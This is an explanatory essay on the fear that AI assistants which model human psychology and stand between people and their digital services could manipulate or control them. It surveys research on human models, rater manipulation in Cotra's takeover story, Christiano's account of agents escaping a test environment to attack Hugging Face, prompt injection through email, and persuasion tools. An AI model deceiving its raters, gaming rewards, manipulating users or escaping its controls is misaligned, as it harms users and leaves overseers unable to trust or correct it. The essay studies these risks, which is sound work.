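# The fear that AI will learn how people work and stand between them and every digital system, and how far it has been studied

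## What the fear claims and what would have to be true

The fear is that an artificial intelligence (AI) that understands people and also stands between them and their electronic systems could steer what they do or leave them unable to manage without it, and that whoever controls the AI could do the same. The fear combines two developments that researchers who study the risks of AI often treat separately. AI systems learn how people think, judge and make mistakes because they learn from what people have written. The same systems are also becoming a way for people to reach their mail, bank, doctor and employer.

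Companies describe product goals with much the same combination. An internal OpenAI strategy document describes an "AI super assistant that deeply understands you" and would serve as the user's "interface to the internet". The document became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI’s vision for ChatGPT* (2025).

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) come close to stating both halves of the fear. They expect today's narrow tools, such as one that answers email and another that orders groceries, to merge into a single "digital concierge" between a person and most or all of the digital services that person uses. This concierge, which Lazar also calls a universal intermediary, would draw on a profile of the user built from all their dealings. They worry more about the power of platform companies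 than about a hostile machine. They also say the merger may never happen, because AI agents may stay too unreliable or too expensive, and shops and news sites may block them.

### Why each half is weaker alone

A system might predict almost perfectly which argument would change a given person's mind and still change very few minds, because it first has to get that person's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that being persuasive is easy compared with getting attention, which is the difficult part. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, also note that distributing content often costs more than producing it. Even a system that has someone's attention can only talk to them, and the person who has to carry out the decision has time to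 sleep on it or ask a friend first.

An intermediary that doesn't understand its users is limited in a different way. A mail server or a payment network handles a large part of daily life but has no model of anyone's fears or habits. Its operator has real power to block, delay and charge, but cannot tell which words would persuade a particular customer at a particular moment. Recommendation systems on shopping and social media sites fall in between. They make statistical guesses about billions of people, a practice that Kapoor and colleagues discuss under the name "stochastic manipulation". It has a small effect across a huge population and usually does little to any single person, as the very low click rates on targeted advertisements suggest. Kapoor and colleagues argue that an AI agent that knew its user as well as a close friend does could intervene with each person individually.

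When people voluntarily open an assistant every day, its operator doesn't need to buy their attention. The assistant can also carry out the choice it recommended, and the operator can record whether the recommendation worked.

### The basic terms

A language model is an AI system that learns to produce language from large amounts of text, most of it written by people. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a mailbox, to carry out a task in several steps instead of only giving an answer. An assistant is the product a person uses to interact with either one.

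Memory is what an assistant stores about a person from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming* described a ChatGPT memory that covers people's preferences, projects and constraints, and has to work for hundreds of millions of users over several years. Permissions determine what an AI agent may read, change or spend, and when it must stop and ask. Engineers say there is a human in the loop when a person reviews and approves each action before it happens.

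The fear involves two sorts of knowledge. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant used the term "human models" for what a system learns about human preferences, thinking and behaviour. A human model concerns people in general, such as their dislike of losses or their tendency to tire of long comparisons. A user model is what the system infers or stores about one person, as in ChatGPT's memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from people who had donated their data. Based on a search for wording such as "remember" or "store", users had explicitly requested only 4% of the entries, and ChatGPT had created the rest without a request. Using a language model to sort the entries, the researchers found psychological information in 52% of them, such as a note that the user fears failure, particularly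 in major career decisions.

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation does so by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Coercion works by restricting a person's acceptable alternatives, a distinction that *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) takes from earlier work. But *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) both treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, so a figure for "persuasion" in such work can include manipulation.

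Manipulation is hard to tell apart from legitimate influence in practice. Secrecy is not a reliable test, because charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail can all happen openly. Bypassing reason is not a reliable test either. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) explains that people accept much testimony without conscious deliberation, and an honest witness is not manipulating anyone. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines manipulation without referring to intent. Under its definition, a language agent manipulates a person if the person responds in a way that benefits the agent, and if the influence bypassed their deliberation, left them with a faulty belief or put them under pressure. The definition is broad enough to include shocking pictures of what smoking does to people, but it can be applied to a machine whose intentions nobody can establish.

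Reliance means using a system and acting on what it produces. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, usually unintended, that leads to measurable failures of judgement or oversight, such as accepting a wrong answer. Dependence is reliance that a person cannot easily reduce, or that weakens their ability or willingness to act without the AI. Heavy use alone does not amount to dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world conversations with language models, does not count long technical sessions as dependence, or even a preference for AI over other help, so long as the other help remains available and functional. For emotional reliance, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) sets the threshold for overreliance at the point where use becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces autonomy, and rejects any cut-off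 based on the amount of use.

### Seven conditions

The full fear requires all of the following.

1. General knowledge of human psychology. The system needs a human model good enough to predict what people will notice, believe and put off. Whether it "understands" in any richer sense makes no difference to the argument.

2. Knowledge of the particular person. The human model covers the common dislike of losses. The user model adds that this person lost money last spring and has not told the family.

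3. Skill in turning both into influence. A doctor may know exactly why a patient smokes and still fail to get them to stop. Kumar and Garrabrant think that for machines the gap is small: a system with accurate models of people is, as a piece of design, close to one that uses those models to manipulate them.

4. A position between the person and their systems, with permission to act. Kapoor and colleagues compare intermediaries by whether they represent one side or go back and forth between both, by whose interests they advance, and by how far they determine what the two sides can do at all. A lawyer should represent one side. The large platforms of today, on their account, are self-interested go-betweens that set the terms.

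5. No easy way round, and no independent check. Guests and hosts on Airbnb sometimes arrange a second visit without the platform. People who leave such dealings to an AI agent have fewer occasions to do so. Checks can also lose their independence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who learns from past papers and gets good marks without knowing the material. A system that models human approval can likewise fit its output to that approval, and the fact that people like a proposal then says less about whether the proposal is good.

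6. Something that does the steering. It may be the AI's own goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that builds up a person's trust and later nudges them, when they are choosing between two actions, towards the one that favours its plan. It may be the interests of an owner or an advertiser, working through default settings and contracts. It may also be a side effect of training: developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this can reward manipulation that no one asked for.

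7. The same influence across many people. A trusted adviser with bad motives can ruin a client. Changing what a society buys, believes or votes for takes the same push on a great many people at once.

All seven conditions hold to a degree, and some make others more likely. An assistant that reads a person's mail builds its user model as it works. That model improves the service, and Kapoor and colleagues expect it to make the assistant harder to leave than an ordinary website, because a rival would start years behind in learning about the user. Multiplying seven separate probabilities as if they were independent would therefore probably underestimate the chance that all seven hold.

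Many of the harms that people discuss under the same heading need only some of the conditions.

| Outcome | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| A fraud that empties one person's account | Psychology, facts about the victim, skill in influence, a fraudster | A standing position between the victim and their systems; large numbers |
| A mass propaganda campaign | Psychology, skill in influence, a sponsor, large numbers | Knowledge of each person; permission to act for them |
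| A platform that favours its own products | Position, weak checks, the owner's interest, large numbers | Any insight into people beyond the fact that they take what is at the top of the list |
| A population that can no longer manage its affairs without AI | Position, no way round, large numbers | Anyone or anything that steers |
| Lasting and unnoticed control over what a population chooses | All seven | Nothing on the list |

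The population that can no longer manage without AI is close to what Bengio and colleagues define as passive loss of control, in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance. Evidence for one row of the table supports another only where both depend on the same conditions. A successful AI fraud is not evidence about platforms, for example, and a company could put its own products first even if language models were poor at understanding people.

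### Choosing a health insurance policy

Someone in the United States who has no health insurance through an employer and must choose a plan on the Affordable Care Act Marketplace, the public exchange for individual health insurance, might ask an AI assistant for help. The assistant would compare the plans, read the letters from their current insurer, choose a policy and sign them up. This is an attractive job to hand over. According to TechTarget's *Consumers turn to AI to shop for health plans during ACA open enrollment* (2026), reporting on a survey by the online insurance marketplace eHealth, 84% of respondents felt the system was confusing by design, and 71% of consumers take the same plan year after year.

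A system can use general psychology from its first answer, before it knows anything about the customer. It can predict that a low premium (the regular payment) will attract them and that a high deductible (what the patient pays before the insurer starts to pay) may go unnoticed. In another poll, eHealth's *Survey* (2026), only 17% of Americans could correctly define five key insurance terms, including these two. Suppose one plan costs $60 a month less than another but has a deductible $3,000 higher, with all else equal. A healthy person who chooses the plan with the lower premium saves $720 over the year, while someone who needs enough treatment to use up the larger deductible ends the year $2,280 worse off.

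Which plan is better depends on the person, so the assistant needs a user model to do the job. KFF Health News' *The Ultimate Adulting Task* (2026) follows a 22-year-old gas station manager who has a chronic joint condition and knows he will need regular appointments and medication. Expected income also matters because it determines the discount, which is 23% on average for a person in their mid-20s earning $50,000 and nearly three-quarters of the cost for someone earning $30,000. The assistant finds such facts in the letters, or already has them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory turns health questions that users regard as passing consultations into lasting traits in a profile.

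An assistant can use the same facts to find the right plan for a person and to find the most effective pitch. If the person is anxious about the rent, it can present the cheaper plan as $720 in hand and leave the deductible in a table further down, without saying anything false. The assistant is manipulating the person if it plays on their anxiety to keep the deductible out of mind. Giving both figures and explaining when the deductible matters would be persuasion, because the person could inspect the reasons and reject them.

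Up to this point the assistant has only advised. Once it has permission to submit the application and pay, it is in the position the fear describes, because recommending and deciding become one step unless the person keeps the final approval.

An assistant might recommend the wrong plan because an insurer paid for a better place on the shortlist, or because the assistant's owner takes a share of each sale. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* has a close parallel. An AI agent that prompts someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk may support that person's interests, but the same prompt may be exploitative manipulation if it is issued mainly to meet an insurer's rules on behaviour. The assistant might also favour the wrong plan without anyone intending it. If training rewards answers that users rate highly, and users rate them on the day they get them, the plan with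 the low premium has the advantage because users may not have to pay the deductible until months later. An AI with goals of its own would gain little from one insurance policy, except the user's trust after a smooth sign-up.

A single bad choice costs one household some money, but if a few assistants chose for a large part of the market, a slight bias in each would move a great deal of money without any one decision looking odd. Nearly half of healthcare consumers in the United States (48%) have turned to AI for help in looking through the plans on offer, according to eHealth, though that is still far short of letting it choose. Governments may help to give a few assistants that role across the market. TechTarget's *CMS solicits information on AI tools for Medicare plan selection* (2026) reports that the US agency in charge of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people,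 asked vendors for tools that recommend plans based on a person's medical claims. The agency also required the vendors to demonstrate their organisational independence.

The person can still check much of what the assistant does. They can withhold permission to pay. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (2026) describes two features that let them read and correct the summary ChatGPT keeps of them and see which stored details shaped an answer. On healthcare.gov, the federal marketplace site, they can look up the recommended plan and work out its cost in a healthy year and in a bad one. A second assistant may help, though two products that run on the same language model may have the same bias. The best check is probably a person with no stake in the sale, such as one of the independent assisters listed on the site, who give free help and, unlike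 brokers, are not allowed to take money from insurance companies. KFF Health News reports that brokers far outnumber assisters, and that the Trump administration cut funding for assisters and similar nonprofits by roughly 90% in 2025. Omissions are the hardest thing to catch, because a shortlist of three plans doesn't show what the assistant dropped. To find out, the person has to go through the full list, which is the work they wanted to hand over.

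## The view that AI could take control by understanding people

A person checking an assistant's recommendation has to rely on their own judgement, which a system with a good human model can predict. Kumar and Garrabrant based their 2019 argument for caution about human models on this problem. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and they wanted more researchers to look for ways to build it safely without human models.

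They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate what is put in front of them, such as approving something after a short look. A human model captures the procedures. It might predict very accurately whether someone will approve a described outcome, and most of the time that answer will match what the person wants. But a powerful system that searches for whatever gets the most approval will tend to find the cases where people approve of something they wouldn't want on reflection. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone aims at it.

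### The transit system that looks good

Suppose a city wants an AGI to design its mass transit. The engineers are not sure the system is safe, so they isolate it and run it on data for a made-up city, then on stranger made-up cities to see how it performs in unfamiliar conditions. It produces designs that look reasonable and supports them with arguments and metrics. The engineers must then decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

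Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision should depend partly on whether the system has a human model. A system that knows about transport but nothing about its inspectors cannot aim for their approval, so if its design impresses them, the most likely explanation is that the design is good. A system with a human model may have tailored the design to win the inspectors' approval. A bad design that looks good may also be easier to find than a good one, which would make the search more likely to end at the bad one.

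As an invented example, suppose half the designs a system submits are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the system learns what inspectors overlook and uses this to get 60% of its bad designs approved, that chance falls to 60%, even though the inspectors are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this loss of independence using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's output and the inspectors' judgement.

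Leaving out the human model does not completely remove the problem. If engineers reject every design that looks wrong and adjust the system until its designs look right, they are also selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only once per round of inspection and repair, whereas a system with a human model can keep fitting its output to the inspectors while it works.

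The argument is strongest where human approval is the only test. Advice about a pension is hard to check, because the result comes decades later and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. A transit design is much easier to test, because engineers can simulate passenger loads or open a single line first. A bad design would probably fail visibly, however well it was presented.

This argument supports one of the seven conditions for the full fear, the loss of an independent check. It assumes that a system has general knowledge of psychology, since it is about what would follow from that.

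### From modelling people to manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument is that bugs and misunderstandings will probably lead engineers to build something close to their intended design but not identical to it, so systems that differ slightly from the design need to be safe too. As a toy example, suppose a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the system's objective, so that it pursues the opposite of what was intended. This mistake is much worse if the intended objective was to satisfy human preferences than if it was to solve puzzles.

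A system that models human psychology well can predict which mistakes its operators will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to its behaviour. This is why Kumar and Garrabrant place modelling people and manipulating them close together "in design space".

One commenter on their essay called this magical thinking. The commenter imagined a police data scientist who wants to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, on past crimes to predict which cases detectives can solve, so that they stop wasting time on the others. The commenter argued that nobody would cancel the project on the grounds that the formula was too similar in design to a system that tries to commit the perfect crime.

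The example shows that knowledge of people isn't enough to produce manipulation, because the formula cannot plan or act and has no goal that its predictions could serve. An assistant that writes messages, remembers its user and carries out tasks already has much of what the formula lacks, but something still has to direct it towards manipulation.

Garrabrant later put the claim differently, in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind. He still thought that a system might slip from modelling people into manipulating them, but he was most concerned with how hard it is for an overseer to tell the two apart. He suggested that with twenty years of real effort, researchers might learn to recognise from a system's internal workings whether it was modelling physics or people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system was modelling people for legitimate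 reasons or trying to manipulate them. An insurance assistant, for example, needs to represent its customer's anxiety about the rent whether it means to help with that anxiety or exploit it.

The police example is a weaker objection to this version, since anyone can read the few numbers in a logistic regression. This version supports two of the conditions, skill in influence and the lack of a check. However, the steering still comes from an accident of design, and Kumar and Garrabrant do not discuss knowledge of particular individuals or a position between people and their electronic systems.

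### Oversight also teaches a system about people

Shah agreed that modeling people brings a risk of manipulation but disagreed about what to do. He thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. A system for sales or marketing has to model them a great deal, whatever the source of its training feedback, while a system for physics needs to do so very little.

Shah's main objection was that a rule against human models would also rule out much human oversight. If people grade only a system's results, such as whether it predicted a protein's shape correctly, it learns little about the graders. If they also grade its reasoning, it has to learn what people consider good reasoning, which teaches it a lot about them. Shah conceded that this could give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, a figure he said he had made up. For a sales system, he thought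 the increase would be more like 1%. He still wanted the oversight, because a system whose reasoning nobody has corrected may reason in ways nobody can follow.

Shah also doubted that an AI's ignorance of people would protect anyone for long. A much more capable system with its own goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could then learn about them quickly. Garrabrant replied that he did not want researchers to rely on the approach forever. Neither man thought the approach was likely to work. Garrabrant considered it neglected and worth some effort, while Shah thought the oversight route was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

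Kumar and Garrabrant had written that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people. Language models are trained on text made by people, which largely settled whether they would develop such models. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, explains why this text teaches psychology. A model can predict one newspaper's wedding announcements by memorising them. To predict many kinds of writing very accurately, it would have to memorise far too much, and crude statistics about words are not good enough. Training therefore pushes it towards more general principles, including what Cotra calls "intuitive psychology".

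Developers can still avoid most human modelling in narrower systems. Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and Garrabrant's was a program that plays the board game Go. But that was never realistic for something like the insurance assistant, which has to know what its customer wants. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves point out that without a human model, someone has to specify the task completely in advance, and that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about.

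### Training that rewards knowledge of the evaluator

After a model has learned general psychology from text, people rate what it does, and further training strengthens whatever earned high ratings. Cotra's main argument is about this stage, and she makes it through a story about a company called Magma, which trains a model called Alex to do scientific research.

Cotra assumes in this story that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training continues to work until models can advance science on their own, and that the companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She considers the assumption about training plausible. She adopts the other two to see what would happen without special efforts to prevent a takeover, not because she believes them.

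Alex learns from its ratings on many tasks what the raters look for, what they don't understand and which biases they have. Cotra compares it to a literature student who knows how a professor's political views affect the marks. Magma's staff also want Alex to know that it is an AI system whose job is to help people, because this makes it a better assistant.

Alex could be honest and always do what Magma intended, or it could do whatever will get the highest rating, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". The two strategies get the same ratings when the raters judge correctly, but playing the training game gets higher ratings when the raters are wrong and Alex knows it. Honesty can therefore at best match it, and only if Magma has removed every situation in which Alex could see that deceit would get a higher rating. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex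 discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get a higher rating by hiding the fact.

More careful raters do not solve this, because Alex then benefits from learning which mistakes they still make. If Magma sets traps and punishes Alex for cheating in them, Alex benefits from learning to recognise traps.

Some people suggested to Cotra that honesty might be a simpler or more natural strategy, so training would favour it even if it got somewhat less reward. She thinks it is risky to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a model that transforms science, yet will still lead to a strategy that predictably gets less reward. That is a good reason for caution, but her comparison establishes only what the ratings reward. Experiments are needed to find out which strategy a model actually learns from them.

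Flattering the raters is very different from taking control, and Cotra points out that students, consultants and politicians routinely flatter the people who judge them. In her story, the catastrophe comes after Magma has put huge numbers of copies of Alex to work on research. The research moves too fast for people to follow, and at some point Alex can get more by seizing control of its rewards than by pleasing the people who give them. So Alex uses its understanding of people mainly to pass inspection, and takes over using technology it has developed.

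Cotra argues that the AI would have a general knowledge of psychology, skill in influencing at least its raters, and goals of its own, and that checks on it would fail. She assumes that Magma runs many copies of the AI and gives them wide access to the world. Her story does not require a user model of each citizen or an assistant that stands between people and their bank.

Paul Christiano returned to the problem of gamed ratings in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on people's ratings, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the three lectures he gave in Toronto. Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own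 goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

In Wiblin's summary of the lectures, current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When penalized, they sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects this to escalate until a system treats the restrictions and the people who impose them as obstacles to its task.

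His main example was an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fakti reports that about 700 agents took part. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano said the agents were trying to get a good mark in the test. Wiblin's summary adds that they did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

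The incident is good evidence that systems trained to score well may go to great lengths to do so. It provides much less evidence about psychology, because the agents broke into computers and did not have to persuade anyone. Christiano expects persuasion to be only one of AI's advantages over humanity, along with hacking, robots and new weapons.

Christiano said he had no quantitative model of the risk and that any number was a subjective opinion. He thought the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and he hoped the real probability was much lower. Infobae reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

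### Persuasion tools in human hands

An AI can help one group persuade another without having goals of its own. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labelled as speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) considered what would happen if AI tools for persuasion improved before AGI arrived. Weak versions of some already existed, such as feeds that determine what people read and software that analyses an audience. He also expected better chatbots and a "coach" that would follow a conversation and advise one side on how to win over the other.

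Kokotajlo thought these tools could overtake human propagandists because they would get more feedback, sooner. A human persuader learns from a limited number of conversations. A system with records of millions could discover that people of a certain type get flustered when someone challenges a particular belief, and that many of them will accept a related argument a week later if the persuader drops the subject at the right moment.

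Small improvements could be enough. One of Kokotajlo's examples is a tool that makes an idea spread 10% better. If that advantage held each time the idea passed to a new group, then after ten rounds the idea would be about 2.6 times as common as without the tool. He expected movements to use such tools on their own members as well as outsiders, which would probably leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies.

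Kokotajlo thought AI propaganda would probably make society worse at reasoning together, but not massively worse, because progress would be gradual and slow and defences would improve too. This still concerned him, since a society that reasons less well is slower to notice dangers from AI and may miss its last chance to act. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools would matter more than the usual problem of aligning AI with human goals. The essay's subtitle was a question about "AI takeover without AGI or agency", and he later called that wording a mistake.

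A commenter objected that persuasion tools could not easily spread an arbitrary goal. People hear competing messages, so someone promoting a bizarre aim would lose to someone using equally good tools to promote ideas that people already find attractive. This objection is strong when messages compete openly, but weaker if a single assistant decides which ones a person sees.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) centres on that possibility. Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, doubted that anyone could easily change people's minds in a short encounter. Political canvassing in the United States seemed to have very small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. She also argued that because humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, few easy tricks should be left to find. Friends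 and partners probably have far more influence than advertisements, but they can only spend personal time with a few people, while an AI could spend it with everyone.

Barnes described three levels of persuasive AI. The most powerful would have an even chance of getting someone who knew it might be lying to trust it above all other sources. A "companion bot" would form an emotional bond over months and influence opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner. The "assistant bot" closely resembles the feared intermediary. It would be reliably right about everyday matters its user could check, so the user would begin to trust it on those they couldn't. They would let it summarise the news and filter what reached them, and eventually they would be locked in to the product.

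The assistant bot is difficult to guard against because the same behaviour can build deserved trust. A user who tests it on train times and restaurant reviews finds it honest, but learns little about how it handles a disputed political question, where its maker may have an interest and the user has no known answer to check it against.

Barnes estimated that $100 million could pay people $20 an hour to hold 30 million ten-minute conversations with a system and report how their opinions had changed. A company could also build a persuasive system unintentionally, because an assistant trained on simple customer feedback would tend to tell people what they wanted to hear and reinforce their existing mistakes.

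She gave the assistant bot and the companion bot each a 30% chance, and the most powerful version a 15% chance, of being technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She called these numbers "very made-up". Overall, she thought the threat from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as that from the standard scenario in which a misaligned AI seeks power, but that a quarter of such scenarios might involve large-scale persuasion.

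Of the seven conditions, Kokotajlo argues mainly for skill in influence and its use on many people at once, and assumes that governments, companies and movements will want to steer people. Barnes covers more of the conditions than anyone else discussed here. She argues for skill in influence, a position between people and their information, lock-in and several possible sources of steering, and assumes that the system can adapt to each user. The assistant she describes filters information and gives advice, but her argument doesn't require it to have permission to spend money or sign forms.

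### Harari's version for the public

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the fear to a much larger audience. In *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*, an essay for The Economist, Harari (2023) wrote that people had previously feared machines that would physically kill, enslave or replace them. He thought the new threat came from AI's ability to manipulate and generate language. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes his warnings about mass-produced political content in the 2024 American presidential race and about cults that might follow machine-written texts.

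By January 2026, Harari had extended the argument from propaganda to institutions. In his talk that month at the World Economic Forum in Davos, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (Harari, 2026), he said that humans conquered the world because language let huge numbers of strangers cooperate, and that even an army depends on someone convincing thousands of people to fight together. He argued that AI will soon use language better than people do and will therefore take over anything made of words, including law, books and religion.

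The last step does not follow from skill with words alone. A court's authority depends on people accepting its rulings and on officials enforcing them. An AI might know every Jewish text better than any rabbi and still have no authority over a congregation that refused to give it any. Harari ended the speech by asking leaders whether they would recognise AIs as legal persons, which implies that people can still withhold authority from them.

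The session's host, a neuroscientist, suggested that people would still value human thought, just as they value human athletes even though machines are faster. Harari asked her to imagine choosing between a human financial adviser with a life story and an AI with no feelings but better advice. This is his best argument for the fear that AI will stand between people and digital systems, because people could hand over their decisions for good reasons and without being deceived. He then described a financial system, created by AIs, that no human could understand, which would also leave nobody able to check the advice.

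His evidence that AI would use such a position against people is weaker. He said that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that the last four years had shown AI agents can acquire a will to survive, but he described no experiments. He also told of a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies, only for the mercenaries to take over the country. The story illustrates the danger of hiring something with a mind of its own, but it doesn't show that AI has aims that could turn it against its employer, which is the point in dispute. Elsewhere in the speech he described a more ordinary way people could be steered, by AIs loyal to a corporation or government abroad, most probably in the United States or China.

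Harari therefore argues that AI is skilled with language, that people are willing to hand over decisions to it, and that it can influence whole societies, but he mostly just asserts that an AI would have goals of its own. He hardly mentions knowledge of the individual until his final remark, about children who might interact mostly with an AI from their first day. He called this the "biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history". Such an AI could have a record of a person's fears and habits going back to before the person could read.

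## The view that control could be lost without a hostile AI

The child in Harari's closing example could come to harm even if the AI had no aims of its own, because the company that owned it would decide how it behaved. In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, had already imagined a similar case in which someone has talked to the same AI companion since their teens, through a subscription service that runs on a company's servers. Lazar compared this to a private company holding a beloved pet hostage. A right-wing billionaire could buy the company and have every companion secretly nudge its user towards more conservative views.

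In this argument the danger comes from whoever controls the AI. In another, known as gradual disempowerment, people could lose control because companies, governments and other institutions no longer need them, even if nobody misuses AI on purpose.

### The universal intermediary

Lazar's companion mainly talks, while his universal intermediary is an AI agent that operates all of a person's digital technology for them. The person says what they want done, and the agent finds the programs and services to do it. Lazar saw a benefit in this, since people who cannot write software could make a computer do almost anything by asking.

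In 2024 he thought a security problem ruled such agents out for the time being. Language models do not clearly separate their user's commands from other text they read, so an attacker can hide a command in an ordinary email. An assistant that sorts someone's mail might obey the command and forward all their private messages to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Engineers could make the assistant ask for approval before it acts, but then the user would lose much of the benefit of automation.

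Even if engineers solve this problem, the question of power remains. Lazar argues that whoever designs an intermediary governs the people who use it, because the design determines which actions are possible and how easy they are. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, point out that today's platforms govern people only while they are on the platform. The owner of a universal intermediary could govern everything its users did online.

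Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar developed this idea into their account of the digital concierge. They expect AI agents to take over most of what people now do on the internet, including buying things and finding things to read or watch. A concierge that handled both shopping and banking could combine a shop's record of what a customer bought with a bank's information about what the customer can afford. It might then add to its user model that the customer spends most freely late at night, just after payday.

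### Three questions about an intermediary

The table applies the three questions Kapoor and colleagues ask about any intermediary to a lawyer, a present-day platform, and the two kinds of AI agent they contrast.

| Intermediary | One side or both? | Whose interests? | How far does it determine what is possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | One side, the client | The client's | Not very far: the law sets most of the limits, and the client can still talk to the other side |
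| Present-day platform | Goes between users, sellers and advertisers | Its own | A long way within its own site: it sets the rules, the ranking and the means of contact |
| Platform agent | Goes between, though it may look like the user's representative | The company's | A long way across most of the services the user reaches |
| Agent advocate | One side, the user | The user's | Less, if the user can inspect it, overrule it and go round it |

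All three answers are matters of degree. A lawyer who takes a referral fee from a surveyor still represents the client but has begun to serve someone else as well. The clearest example for the third question is a site such as eBay, which detects and blocks attempts by users to exchange contact details, removing the option of dealing directly even though the buyer and seller might both prefer it.

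A platform agent is harder to judge than a website because it takes instructions from the user, as a lawyer would. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) analyses this as a version of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, cannot fully observe the work, and may end up with an agent that pursues other interests. The paper describes AI agents that may become "double agents", working for the user while also favouring "shadow principals" such as an advertiser or the company that supplies the model. Users who believe they have exclusive control have no reason to look for such influence or resist it. In the insurance example, the customer is the principal, and an insurer that pays for a better place on the shortlist is a shadow principal.

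### The four harms of platform agents

Kapoor and colleagues argue that platforms already cause four kinds of harm and that platform agents would make each one worse. The first is surveillance. They are most concerned that a company can use the data it collects to influence people against their own interests, which a platform agent could do to each person individually.

Lazar and Cuéllar, like Barnes, expect a trusted relationship to influence people more than advertising does, and they think an AI companion could build one at almost no cost. The companion might pose as a human. A manipulator might also start a friendship in person and leave the AI to keep it going, or take over a companion that the user had befriended knowing it was an AI. Lazar and Cuéllar say nobody yet knows how effective such manipulation would be.

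A government could use the same knowledge. Lazar and Cuéllar describe AI agents that search a state's surveillance records, identify people who do not comply and act against them. Agents that also worked as universal intermediaries would have far more information about each person's tastes and allegiances than current systems do.

In markets, the harm comes from controlling which products people choose. A company could have its agent favour its own goods, or those of sellers who advertise with it or share revenue with it. Users can now partly avoid this by doing their own research, though this is somewhat inconvenient. People who rely on an agent for everyday purchases would do less of that research, and might not know enough about the alternatives to notice a bad recommendation.

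Companies would also gain more complete control over people's attention. Most people get their news from several platforms and come across some variety, despite fears about filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with. If one agent browsed for them, the company that owned it could decide both what reached them and how the agent presented it. Kapoor and colleagues add that an agent could express approval or disapproval of its user's tastes and decisions. The company could then shape what people want as well as what they are offered.

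The last harm is that platform companies could enforce their own rules through agents. A social media company can delete a post after someone publishes it, but an agent can refuse to publish it at all. AI companies already train language models to refuse certain requests, and a platform company could use the same methods to impose its rules on everything people do through an agent. Skilled users can often get around such training, but Kapoor and colleagues think it constrains ordinary users well enough to give companies this power, whether or not the rules are legitimate. Many refusals would be welcome, such as refusing to help with fraud. The objection is that a private company would decide which actions to prevent across most of a person's digital life.

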